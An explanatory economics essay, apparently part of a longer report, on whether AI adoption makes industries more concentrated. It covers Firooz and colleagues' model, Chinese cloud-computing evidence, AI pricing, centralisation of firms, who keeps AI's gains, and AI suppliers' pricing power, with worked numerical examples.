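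The link with markups lasted longer, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. When Firooz and colleagues included industries with fewer than five listed companies, the link disappeared for 2010 to 2018 but remained for 2019 to 2025. They also measure the markup as sales divided by the cost of goods sold, which leaves out much of what a company spends on software and research, so a higher markup does not necessarily mean more profit.

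Job advertisements are a rough guide to AI use. Firooz and colleagues combined an established list of AI skills with a list of generative AI terms drawn up with ChatGPT. Some of the added terms have other meanings. "PPO" is a way of training AI models but also a common type of American health plan, and "transformers" can be electrical equipment. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, searched the same advertisements using only the established list and put the AI share at about 0.1 percent in 2010. The longer list gives a share nearly five times as high for that year, when generative AI did not exist. Such errors weaken any measured link, but they should have done so in both periods, so they do not easily explain why the link faded.

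### Why concentration could rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which firms differ in productivity. A firm that adopts AI pays a fixed cost to reorganise work and train staff. It can then replace some ordinary labour with AI and workers who know how to use it, which lowers the cost of each extra unit. The most productive firms are also the largest, so they save enough to cover the fixed cost first, as large farms did with tractors.

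Suppose one firm sells 1,000 units and ten others sell 100 each, so the large firm has half the market. AI raises an adopter's sales by 10 percent and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If the large firm adopts alone, its share rises to 52.4 percent (1,100 of 2,100). If all eleven firms adopt, its share returns to 50 percent (1,100 of 2,200). The table adds a stage in which AI improves before the small firms adopt it, doubling an adopter's gain to 20 percent.

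| Stage | Large firm's sales | Small firms' total sales | Large firm's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 2,750 |
| Large firm adopts | 1,100 | 1,000 | 52.4% | 2,971 |
| AI improves | 1,200 | 1,000 | 54.5% | 3,182 |
| Five small firms adopt | 1,200 | 1,100 | 52.2% | 2,953 |
| All the small firms adopt | 1,200 | 1,200 | 50.0% | 2,750 |

The rise from 2,971 to 3,182 comes from an existing user getting more out of AI, which Firooz and colleagues call the AI-usage channel. The later fall comes from new users, the AI-adoption channel. Better AI strengthens both channels, but the growth of existing users dominates when few firms use AI, and adoption by new users matters more once AI is cheap enough for many smaller firms.

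In this example, concentration only returns to its starting level. It would end lower if AI helped small firms more than large ones. If the large firm gained 20 percent and the small firms 40 percent, the large firm's final share would be 46.2 percent. Barwick and colleagues found a similar pattern among online shops in China. The example also assumes that all growth comes from new demand. If the large firm instead took its extra 100 sales from the others, its share would rise to 55 percent while it was the only firm using AI.

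Markups need not rise with concentration. The model assumes that larger firms face less elastic demand and so charge higher markups. With its parameter values, a firm of typical size faces a demand elasticity of about 7.2 and charges 1.16 times the cost of an extra unit. The multiple is 1.20 for a firm that sells twice as much and 1.13 for one that sells half as much.

AI can spread because it becomes cheaper to use or because the fixed cost of adopting it falls. In both cases, concentration rises and then falls. If AI becomes cheaper to use, costs drop for every firm that uses it. Those firms keep part of the saving, and the average markup keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall. If only the fixed cost falls, existing users save nothing on each unit, and the average markup eventually falls as smaller firms with lower markups win more sales.

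Because markups kept rising with AI use after 2019, Firooz and colleagues infer that cheaper AI drove most of the change. They measure AI's price by the price of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and estimate that it fell by a factor of about 43 between 2010 and 2025. That fall makes their inference plausible, but the inference depends on the link between AI use and markups, which held up in both of their samples only after 2019.

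### Is the turning point at 15 percent?

With the model's settings, concentration peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues compare this with an American adoption rate of about 18 percent, which is past the peak, and conclude that industries should become less concentrated as AI spreads further.

The model's settings were chosen to match several facts about the American economy, and in the version that fits best, 15.2 percent of firms use AI, not 18. That puts this version almost exactly at the peak of concentration. Its fixed cost is 0.0289, and concentration peaks at a fixed cost of about 0.03, so an error of 4 percent in the fixed cost could put the economy on the other side of the peak.

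The actual adoption rate is also uncertain. Based on answers to the Census Bureau's older, narrower question, it was about 10 percent in late 2025, below the peak, but answers to the broader question that replaced it give a rate above the peak. Adopters in the model have also paid to reorganise their work and employ people with AI skills, while a firm can count as an AI user in the Census survey without doing either.

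The peak also comes too late to explain the evidence that prompted the model. Fewer than 4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI. Even if the broader question would have doubled that figure, most of the years from 2019 to 2025 fall before the peak, when industries that used more AI should still have been growing more concentrated. A turning point well below 15 percent would fit the evidence better. American industries would then already be further past the peak, which would strengthen the prediction that concentration will fall but weaken the model behind it.

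The peak is near 15 percent partly because Firooz and colleagues measure concentration in the model as the share of sales held by the largest tenth of firms. Until a tenth of firms use AI, every new user belongs to this group and adds to its share, and only later adopters can reduce it. Concentration also rises and then falls when they measure the share of the top 1 percent, but the adoption rate at which it peaks may differ.

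Data on listed companies are poorly suited to detecting the fall in concentration that the model predicts. In the model, small adopters reduce concentration, but most small firms are private, so their sales are missing from the data. Job advertisements also miss many of them, because a shop that subscribes to an AI service has no reason to hire an AI engineer. The link between AI use and concentration must therefore have faded after 2019 because medium-sized listed companies kept up with the largest, or for an unrelated reason such as the pandemic. Data on private firms might show that concentration fell, or that it rose because many of those firms closed.

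The number of firms using or refusing AI is fixed in the model, so a laggard sells less but stays in business, and the last step of Cochrane's treadmill is missing. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries*, by Beraja and Buera, models an industry over its whole life. Many firms enter, most leave in a shakeout, and the industry finally becomes concentrated as the few survivors grow through innovation. American tractor makers went through a similar shakeout in the 1920s. If industries that use AI follow this course, small firms could adopt it and concentration could fall just before the shakeout.

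Concentration also depends on how easily laggards can copy the leaders. Brodzicki (2024), in *Heterogeneous Firms and AI Adoption*, models firms that must reach a minimum productivity to survive and that learn something from AI users even if they do not adopt AI themselves. In this model, concentration becomes strong when the fixed cost is high and little of this knowledge spreads, especially if adoption keeps accelerating. The industry is more stable if adoption levels off. The benefit of AI also varies by chance between firms, which widens the gap between successful adopters and other firms.

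### Firms' own data and a subsidy for AI

In Firooz and colleagues' model, concentration rises and then falls, even in a version where every sale produces data that makes the seller's own AI more effective. Large firms have more records of customers and transactions, so one might expect this effect to keep their lead growing. The main version leaves it out because firms are still reluctant to feed private records into AI systems.

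This is good news for small firms, but the model cannot show whether a firm with a head start would use that lead to drive others out before they had adopted AI, because sales, data and AI quality all change at once in it. In reality, more sales would bring more data, then better AI, then more sales, and a leader could pull further ahead each year.

Firooz and colleagues also used the model to study whether governments should pay firms to use AI. The best subsidy they found was about 3 percent of adopters' sales, which in the model benefits people as much as a 0.35 percent increase in consumption. When firms can use their own data, the best subsidy is 4 percent and the gain is 0.40 percent.

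Firms with market power sell less than would be best for their customers, and the subsidy helps by encouraging them to sell more. It also leads smaller firms to adopt AI, which lowers the largest tenth of firms' share of sales, although the average markup rises. Beyond about 3 percent the gains shrink, and a large enough subsidy leads so many small firms to adopt AI that productivity falls. A tax on AI users would at first make industries more concentrated, perhaps because the smallest users would give up AI before the largest did.

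Much of the subsidy would go to firms that already use AI. In the example above, when the large firm and five small ones have adopted, the large firm makes two-thirds of adopters' sales and would receive two-thirds of the subsidy. The model also assumes that the government can fund the subsidy with a tax that does not discourage work. Real taxes do discourage work, and a gain of 0.35 percent is small enough for this to matter.

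### What happened in China when computing became cheap

Chinese records cover firms of every size, including those that closed. In 2013 the Chinese government let foreign companies sell cloud computing (computing power delivered over the internet) through local partners. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM announced services that year, several Chinese providers opened, and prices fell sharply. *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) used this price drop to compare cloud computing with AI. Both became cheaper to use, but AI also required data and specialists.

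Lu and colleagues measured each industry's exposure to cloud computing and AI from the business descriptions its firms had registered by 2012. Words such as "web" and "software" counted towards cloud computing, and "algorithms" and "automation" towards AI. They compared 89 industries before and after 2013. The table shows the changes associated with one standard deviation more exposure.

| | Exposure to cloud computing | Exposure to AI |
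|---|---|---|
| New firms | +13% to +25% | no clear change |
| Closures among small firms | +18% | +1% |
| Closures among medium-sized firms | +14% | -5% |
| Closures among large firms | +12% | -22% |
| HHI, based on sales | -19% to -28% | +10% to +14% |

Cloud computing led more firms to start and more to close, and industries became less concentrated. AI made industries more concentrated, mainly because large firms survived more often. If 5 in 100 firms of every size had closed each year before 2013, greater exposure to AI would have reduced closures to 3.9 in 100 among large firms and raised them to only 5.05 among small firms. Large firms in industries more exposed to AI were also less likely to be acquired. American farming, by contrast, consolidated mostly because smaller farms disappeared.

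A separate check on listed Chinese companies supports the idea that fixed costs explain the difference. Companies' buildings and equipment fell relative to their income after they first reported using cloud computing, but rose after they first reported using AI. This ratio measures a company's assets, not the cost of adopting AI, so the support is indirect.

The results for AI mostly concern older technology. The concentration data end in 2016 and the closure data in 2018, before firms could rent a language model. Many of the industries that scored high for AI and low for cloud computing were in manufacturing, where "automation" probably meant factory machinery. The Chinese government also introduced policies in 2013 to encourage cloud computing and related technologies, so cheaper computing may not explain the whole effect. Still, this is the most direct evidence that AI can concentrate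 an industry without driving out many small firms.

### Old and new kinds of AI

Cheaper computing and better language models may affect concentration in opposite ways. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, model firms that learn from their data but need AI to make sense of it. Without enough AI, extra data only causes confusion and can lower a firm's profits. Cheaper computing therefore helps firms that already have a lot of data. But a firm with little AI can compete if it gets data that someone else has processed, and Mihet and colleagues expect this to reduce concentration.

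Firooz and colleagues write in their summary that their evidence fits both predictions. When Amazon's cloud service made computing cheaper, large firms with a lot of data gained and industries became more concentrated. When language models made raw data easier to use, smaller firms that had used less AI gained and concentration fell. For example, a bank with 20 years of loan records benefits from cheaper computing because it has data to process. A small broker whose records are letters and emails gains little from cheaper computing, but it can use a language model to read them.

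This seems to contradict the finding from China that cheap cloud computing made industries less concentrated. The difference is probably in how firms used the computing power. A Chinese start-up could rent it to run a website instead of buying its own machines, which saves money for small firms in particular. Training a prediction system on a large set of customer records favours firms that have those records. Lu and colleagues' results for AI-exposed industries are consistent with this explanation.

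The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) distinguishes generative AI from older kinds of AI, and firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Its data on individual firms show no significant increase in market power among those that adopted older kinds of AI. For generative AI, the OECD could only estimate which firms are most exposed. Those estimates suggest opportunities for smaller firms and advantages for firms that already had stronger capabilities, but they do not show which effect is larger.

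Developing AI was more clearly linked to market power. Markups grew faster where there was more AI patenting, especially in the information and communication technology sector, whose firms sell AI. Sales were also more concentrated where a few firms did most of the AI innovation. AI development may explain the markups in Firooz and colleagues' data. A software company that builds AI products and a retailer that uses them both advertise for AI specialists, so the two cannot be told apart by their job advertisements. If software companies account for most of the rise in markups, that rise is weak evidence about firms that only use AI.

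### AI that sets prices

Some firms use AI to set prices, which could raise markups directly. Managers traditionally review prices now and then for broad groups of products, while an AI system can change prices continuously and adjust them for particular groups of customers. Adams and colleagues tracked this practice through job advertisements that asked for AI skills and mentioned pricing. The share of all pricing jobs that asked for AI skills rose from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 1.34 percent in early 2024. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to place these advertisements, and a firm with 10 percent more sales was about one percentage point more likely to do so.

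The study compared listed companies' growth between 2010 and 2023 with the rise in the AI share of their pricing advertisements. The table shows the extra growth that went with each additional percentage point of AI share, by number of employees in 2010.

| Size in 2010 | Sales | Markup |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | no clear change | no clear change |
| Middle third | +1.7% | +1.2% |
| Largest third | +3.2% | no clear change |

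A medium-sized company whose AI pricing jobs rose from zero to 5 percent of all its pricing jobs would have sold almost 9 percent more and had a markup about 6 percent higher. The largest companies grew more but did not raise their markups. They may already have had skilled pricing teams, in which case AI would have helped them find more customers rather than raise prices. Adams and colleagues suggest that the result may also depend on how markups are measured.

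In Adams and colleagues' model, markups rise without any agreement between competitors because a single seller learns more about what different customers will pay and sets prices closer to the most profitable level. Hadfield and Koh describe pricing programs that learn to avoid undercutting one another, which would raise markups further. Customers with little choice of seller are the most exposed to both effects.

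These are correlations, and growing companies may hire more pricing specialists because they are growing. The measure also lags behind actual use. Uber, the ride-hailing company, began to automate its surge prices in about 2012, but Adams and colleagues found its first AI pricing advertisements only in 2013, because engineers in other jobs had done the early work. Small firms often buy pricing software from outside suppliers and never advertise such a job, which may partly explain why the data show no measurable gain among the smallest companies.

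### Bigger firms with less local control

All of these studies assume that decisions will be divided between headquarters and branches, or between chains and independent shops, much as they are now. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI would change this division and favour larger, more centralized firms. They start from a 1945 essay in which the economist Friedrich Hayek claimed that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. For the same reason, a café manager who knows local tastes may run the place better than a head office could.

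Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask who should own the café. A manager who owns it has a strong reason to learn local tastes, because the owner keeps the benefit even after falling out with the chain. A manager employed by the chain has less to gain, but headquarters can coordinate purchases and menus across all its cafés. In their model, as long as only the manager can have the local knowledge, it is better for the manager to own the café, because headquarters cannot use it well without that knowledge.

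AI could weaken Hayek's case by recording what used to be in people's heads. Sales records can reveal that customers on one street prefer peppermint ice cream, and AI can find such patterns without anyone having to describe them. It could also let headquarters deal with more information at once. In the model, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Here N is the number of branches and K is the number that headquarters can follow. Coordination makes a manager's extra effort λ times as valuable, and α is the share of the effort's value that a manager could achieve without headquarters. Suppose a chain has 100 branches and α is 0.1. If headquarters can follow only 25 branches, λ must be at least about 4.4 for the condition to hold. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, λ needs to be only about 1.1. Central ownership is better whenever the condition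 holds, but it can also be better when the condition does not hold.

The early evidence for this argument comes from ordinary computers. In the 1980s, each Mrs. Fields Cookies shop got instructions from a computer system at headquarters on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and give away samples. Walmart's head office decided what every store would stock. The share of American retail sales made by retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. These facts fit Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that large chains won because they could spread the cost of software over more shops.

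Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also name conditions that would favour smaller firms or more local control. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as how a customer's mood changes during a conversation, and AI may lack examples of rare cases. Decisions needed within milliseconds may not leave time to consult a distant system. Laws can limit mergers, give people the right to move their data to a competitor, or require a licensed professional to make certain decisions. People may also prefer a human judge or therapist. Local managers may do better when conditions change quickly.

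Knowledge can also spread outwards. If a chain's methods for ordering stock and planning shifts are built into software that anyone can rent, an independent café can use them too. *The Headless Firm* makes a similar case for smaller companies that buy services from one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could make local ownership workable where it was not before, but they expect central ownership to prevail wherever coordination between branches is valuable enough.

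Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are writing about AI that could do all the mental work people do, and they expect the exceptions to shrink as AI approaches that point. Their long-run prediction therefore differs from that of Firooz and colleagues. In Firooz and colleagues' model, AI lowers the costs of any firm that pays to adopt it, so small firms can catch up. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI removes one of the reasons for having small firms, and cheaper access to AI would not restore it. They suggest testing this by checking whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers.

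MacDonald and Hoppe say large family farms survive partly because it is difficult to manage soil and weather from a distance, a task that requires the kind of local knowledge Hayek described. Sensors and satellite images already record some of this knowledge about individual fields. If AI could use those records as well as an experienced farmer uses memory, one of the main obstacles to company-run farms would be smaller. But a family that owns its land would still have a stronger reason to look after it than a hired manager would.

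## 2025 to 2026: who keeps the gains from AI

Suppose an accounting firm charges $1,000 for a tax return, and AI cuts the cost of preparing it from $900 to $600. At first the firm keeps the extra $300. That money goes to clients if rivals buy the same software and lower their fees, or to the software company if it raises its price. In Cochrane's treadmill theory of farming, farmers lost their gains from new technology to shoppers and, in the later version, to landowners. Firms don't need land to use AI, but nearly all of them need a supplier, which could take the gains as landowners did.

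Who keeps the gains affects how far early adopters can pull ahead. A firm that keeps the $300 saving can use it to buy or undercut its rivals, while a firm that passes it on has to find a new saving to get ahead again.

### When rivals' AI does no harm

In the treadmill model, a new technology lowers the cost of making the same product. *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) instead models AI as a better forecast of demand, and in that model firms that lag in adopting AI do not always lose.

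In Gans's model, firms sell an identical product that they cannot store, and none can influence its price. They must hire workers before demand arrives, but firms with AI already know how strong it will be, so they hire more when the price will be high and fewer when it will be low.

Suppose weak and strong demand are equally likely, and doubling output takes four times as much labour. Without AI, every firm makes 100 units with $500 of labour. The price is $5 when demand is weak and $15 when it is strong, so the average profit is $500. The first firm to adopt AI makes 50 units when the price is $5 and 150 when it is $15, which raises its average profit to $625.

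| Firms using AI | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Adopter's average profit | Laggard's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one | $5.00 | $15.00 | $625 | $500 |
| Half | $6.00 | $14.00 | $580 | $500 |
| Nearly all | $6.67 | $13.33 | $556 | $500 |

As more firms adopt the forecasting system, more of them cut back in weak periods and expand in strong ones, which steadies prices and makes the forecast less valuable. Firms without the system lose nothing, because the average price is still $10. If the system costs $80, firms stop adopting it once half of them have it, and the other half have no reason to adopt it or to leave the market.

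The result depends on α, the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses one percent more labour. The example uses an α of one half, the dividing line between adoption lowering and raising the average price. At an α of two-thirds, the first adopter would produce 25 percent more on average than its rivals, because it expands so much when the price is high. Many such adopters would lower the average price, and laggards would lose money as they do on the treadmill. At an α of one-third, the first adopter would produce about 3 percent less on average than its rivals. Adoption would then raise the average price, and laggards would gain.

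In the model, α is also roughly the share of revenue that a firm spends on inputs it can change quickly, mainly labour. Laggards should therefore suffer most in businesses that depend on staff whose hours are easy to adjust. Even there, if firms with AI suddenly compete for workers, laggards can guess that demand is about to rise.

All this holds while each firm's equipment is fixed. In the long run, firms invest until none earns more than a normal return. Gans finds that the average price is then lower for any value of α, so customers receive the lasting benefit.

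Gans published this model before ChatGPT, and it describes AI that forecasts sales better than it describes AI that drafts contracts. Barwick and colleagues found that AI tools helped Chinese shops most where demand was hard to predict, which is consistent with the model. But AI that does part of the work lowers the cost of each unit, and Gans accepts that such cost-cutting technologies normally reduce the profits of firms without them.

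### How long a head start lasts

In *Claude Code 17* (February 2026), the economist Scott Cunningham applied the long-run argument to people, arguing that researchers who had taken up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would lose their advantage as others learned to use it. Economists call this the zero-profit condition, in which newcomers keep entering a competitive market until no extra profit is left to attract them. Accountants who learned the first spreadsheet programs, VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3, also lost their edge as the skill became common, though accounting itself improved.

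Cunningham still recommends adopting early, because it takes only some money and time, while holding back when others adopt could be a serious disadvantage. The last farm to adopt on the treadmill does so for the same reason. About 1,400 new economics PhDs were competing for around 400 permanent-track university jobs. If AI helps all of them write better papers, universities get better research, but about 1,000 candidates still won't get one of those jobs.

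He also cites experiments in which AI helped the least experienced workers most. New customer support agents became 34 percent more productive, compared with 14 percent for the average agent. If the same holds for firms, AI should narrow the lead of those with the best staff. But the experiments gave people the same tool, whereas in Britain the better-managed firms were more likely to adopt AI.

Early adopters' leads may also be short because AI tools change so fast that their advantage "vanishes as fast as it accrues", according to an article in the American magazine The Argument. Someone who spent 2025 learning to work around a model's weaknesses may find that the 2026 model no longer has them.

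Both arguments are strongest for skills anyone can learn and tools anyone can buy. Anyone could buy a spreadsheet program, but the software associated with rising concentration after 1990 was mostly proprietary. A firm that has reorganised its work around AI or trained a model on its own records has something a competitor cannot get by buying a subscription.

### Whether prices have fallen as farm prices did

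Few service industries meet all three conditions that made farm prices fall: the products were identical, anyone could buy the machine, and no seller could hold the price up.

In outsourced customer service, competition should pass much of the saving from AI to clients, because many companies offer the service and a client can compare bids for answering the same calls. On the OECD's figures, an AI agent costs roughly a tenth as much per exchange as a human. But many companies answer their own customers, and they can pass on the saving only through the prices of what they sell. If customer service takes 5 percent of a company's revenue, a 90 percent cut in its cost can lower prices by at most 4.5 percent.

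The cost of checking can also limit how far AI lowers translation prices. Suppose a professional translation costs $100, of which $60 is for drafting and $40 for checking. If AI makes the draft almost free, competition can push the price towards $40 but not much lower until checking also gets cheaper. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes this point with corn, which sells for about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing, packaging and shops. Customers who accept an unchecked draft can make one themselves, so professional translators may lose work even where their fees don't fall.

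Accounting fees should fall more slowly, because clients often stay with one firm for years. The investors buying up accounting firms are in effect betting on this, because AI would not make those firms more profitable if competition forced them to pass the whole saving on to clients.

Software companies have a similar protection when their products hold a customer's data, but makers of AI coding tools have much less of it. *Scarcity and Abundance in 2025* (2025) reports Amjad Masad's view that customers can switch between these tools so easily that they get practically all the value. Masad had little reason to exaggerate, since his company, Replit, sells such a tool.

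The surveys suggest that most firms had few gains to pass on by early 2026, when few executives reported any effect on sales per employee. The small Chinese shops that adopted AI sold more with no sign of discounting, since their average order value rose slightly. Medium-sized American companies that used AI to set prices tended to have higher markups. Neither result resembles the fall in farm prices after a good machine spreads, although a company can raise its markup while cutting its price if its costs fall faster.

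### The falling price of AI

The price of AI has fallen faster than farm prices did. Language models of a given quality cost nearly 80 percent less in April 2026 than in January 2024, a fall of about half each year, according to the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Over the same period, the number of developers making language models rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models in use rose from 22 to 453. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price has risen from two to eight in three years, and a model usually remains the best at its price for only a few months.

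Developers are therefore on a treadmill too, but demand for their product differs from demand for food. When every farm in the earlier example adopted the new method, buyers spent less in total. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Some of this growth came from better models and some was probably taken from rivals, so it does not measure the elasticity of demand. Still, a developer can cut its prices quickly and grow, which most farmers could not do.

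A lower price per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge, does not always mean a lower bill, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, as the OECD points out. If the price falls by 80 percent but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Anthropic's customers nevertheless paid 40 percent less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, according to company figures reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

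The supplier's share of the gain looks small for ordinary office work. Rijo also reports that business users of Claude who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month each on average. If an employee costs $6,000 a month and AI saves 5 percent of that person's time, the saving is $300, and the employer keeps at least $225 of it. But about 11,900 customers spend over $100,000 on Claude, and they need large savings to justify the bill.

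Prices could rise if developers have been selling below cost. The 2026 forum post *labor and capital allocation in agentic software production* guessed from the developers' 2025 losses that the real cost of Claude Code was at least twice what users paid. Anthropic's later results weaken that argument. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, was 11 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some of the heaviest subscribers may still pay less than they cost to serve, but investors were no longer subsidizing Anthropic's customers as a group.

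### Whether buyers can switch

Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card payments by 174 million American consumers to study how readily people switch between AI services. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for at least one of the four main services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok), nearly always on a plan costing $30 a month or less. Depending on the service, only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers were still paying for it a year later.

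Switching rose around the release of major new models, which is stronger evidence of competition than low retention alone, since customers may leave simply because they found little use for AI. Egan and colleagues also estimated a model of consumer choice, in which people cared much more about having some AI service than about having a particular one, and reacted strongly to price. They expect consumers to keep a large share of the benefits unless one developer pulls well ahead in quality.

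The study leaves out purchases by businesses, which bring in about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. A sole trader with a monthly subscription probably behaves much like the consumers in the data. A company that has connected a model to its customer records has to rewrite software, test the new model and check its security before it can switch. If that work costs $20,000 and a rival supplier is 30 percent cheaper, a company spending $500,000 a year on AI recovers the cost in less than two months. A company spending $5,000 a year would need about 13 years. Large buyers could therefore get good terms from suppliers while smaller ones stay with their current supplier.

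Large customers seem to switch AI suppliers. Anthropic's filing describes the volatility of its large customers as a business risk, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026). The OECD warns, however, that switching may get harder as agents become part of a company's other systems, especially if suppliers bundle AI with security products.

### If one supplier set the price

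*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) uses a trade model in which a country's firms buy AI from a single foreign supplier, which can charge a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. New firms enter the industry until none makes a profit, so adopters eventually keep none of the gain from AI, which goes either to their customers or to the supplier.

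Suppose customers spend $100 million on an industry's products, and firms set prices 25 percent above the cost of each unit. Each firm has fixed costs of $200,000. The industry can support 100 firms, because one-fifth of its sales, or $20 million, is left to cover fixed costs. AI cuts the cost of a unit from $80 to $40 before fees.

| | Fee per unit | Access fee per firm | Price to customers | Number of firms |
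|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | none | $100 | 100 |
| AI is free | $0 | $0 | $50 | 100 |
| Supplier charges only for use | $40 | $0 | $100 | 100 |
| Government caps the fee per unit at $30 | $30 | $141,000 | $87.50 | 59 |

The supplier's fees in the last two rows are the highest that firms would pay rather than return to the old method. In the third row, the supplier takes the entire saving. The cap in the last row lowers the price, but the supplier makes up for it with an access fee that reduces the number of firms to 59. Customers in the model value variety, so the lower price only just compensates them for having fewer firms to choose from. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend either controlling both fees or ensuring that a monopolist sets neither. The example holds wages and total spending constant, whereas their full model lets both change.

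The access fee consolidates the industry even though every firm has the same technology and costs. It acts like any other fixed cost of adoption, except that the supplier sets it. With 59 equal firms, the HHI would still be only about 170, so the firms would be larger but unable to dominate the market.

Eight developers compete on price and quality, so none is close to this position today. The markets that supply them are more concentrated. In 2023, according to figures cited by the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors and three companies had 74 percent of cloud computing. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of what firms pay developers for AI therefore goes to companies that make chips and run data centres.

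### What farm-machine makers earned

Mechanised farming is a reassuring precedent, since machines replaced most farm labour without making their manufacturers rich relative to the whole economy. According to AI Frontiers, the sales and stock market value of companies such as John Deere are tiny compared with the economy. American business investment in computers and software is also a small share, peaking at around 4 percent of national output. The argument is that when a machine does a job far better than people, the product becomes cheap and people spend their money on other things.

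When suppliers compete, buyers can save more from a machine that does the work at a lower cost. If a machine does $100 of work for $95, they can save up to $5. If it does the work for $5, they can save up to $95. A monopolist, however, could charge nearly $100 for the use of either machine.

Comparing farm suppliers with the whole economy is also a weak test. Farming now employs less than 2 percent of American workers, so its suppliers would look small even if they took most of farmers' gains. A fairer test would compare what farmers pay for machines with what the machines save them, particularly now that three companies sell most of the large tractors. AI developers, unlike farm suppliers, sell to almost every industry, so a modest share of each customer's savings could add up to a large sum.

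### Developers as the first users

AI developers write software for a living, which is one of the jobs AI does best. This makes them very early adopters as well as suppliers, unlike tractor makers, who did not grow wheat for a living. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

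Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that programmers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Suppose a programmer writes 1,000 lines and AI adds 9,000 lines that are worth a tenth as much each. There is ten times as much code, but it is worth only 1.9 times the programmer's own work. Models have improved greatly since that guess, so both the value of each AI-written line and the overall gain are probably higher now.

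AI companies also pay only the running costs of their own models, while their customers pay full price. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, a software developer's 2026 blog post, notes that employees of AI companies can set agents to work on doubtful ideas without worrying about the bill. When computing power is short, though, this use costs the company revenue, because it could have sold that computing power to customers.

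Leading AI developers get the strongest models first, and they continue to hold stronger models than they sell. News reports had described a model of extraordinary ability for months before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*.

Such a lead could last if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two developers each improve their models by one unit a month, one is three months ahead, and the pace doubles once a developer's models reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and gains six units in the next three months, while its rival gains three. The rival then speeds up too and stays three months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from three units to six. If the rival never reached that level, the gap would keep growing.

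In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and he notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The claim suggests that Anthropic expects its rivals to do the same, in which case a company may need to use AI to improve AI just to keep up, and doing so may not put it ahead. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was larger than that of the whole first half, but Mowshowitz judges that the company lost ground to OpenAI and others in those months because its models were relatively weaker, even though Claude was writing most of its code.

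Developers' customers face a different risk, which is being denied access to the best models. So far, a firm that adopts AI late has usually been able to rent much the same model as its rivals. The OECD warns that giving only selected companies access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Late adopters without that access could not catch up by buying a subscription.

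An AI developer could also use its best model to compete with its own customers. OpenAI already shares in the profits of one group of adopters through its stake in Thrive Holdings. A tractor maker would have needed its customers' land to take over their business, but an AI developer would mainly need computing power and clients willing to switch firms. Competing this way would be easier in software than in accounting, where a licensed professional may have to sign the work and clients tend to stay with their firm.
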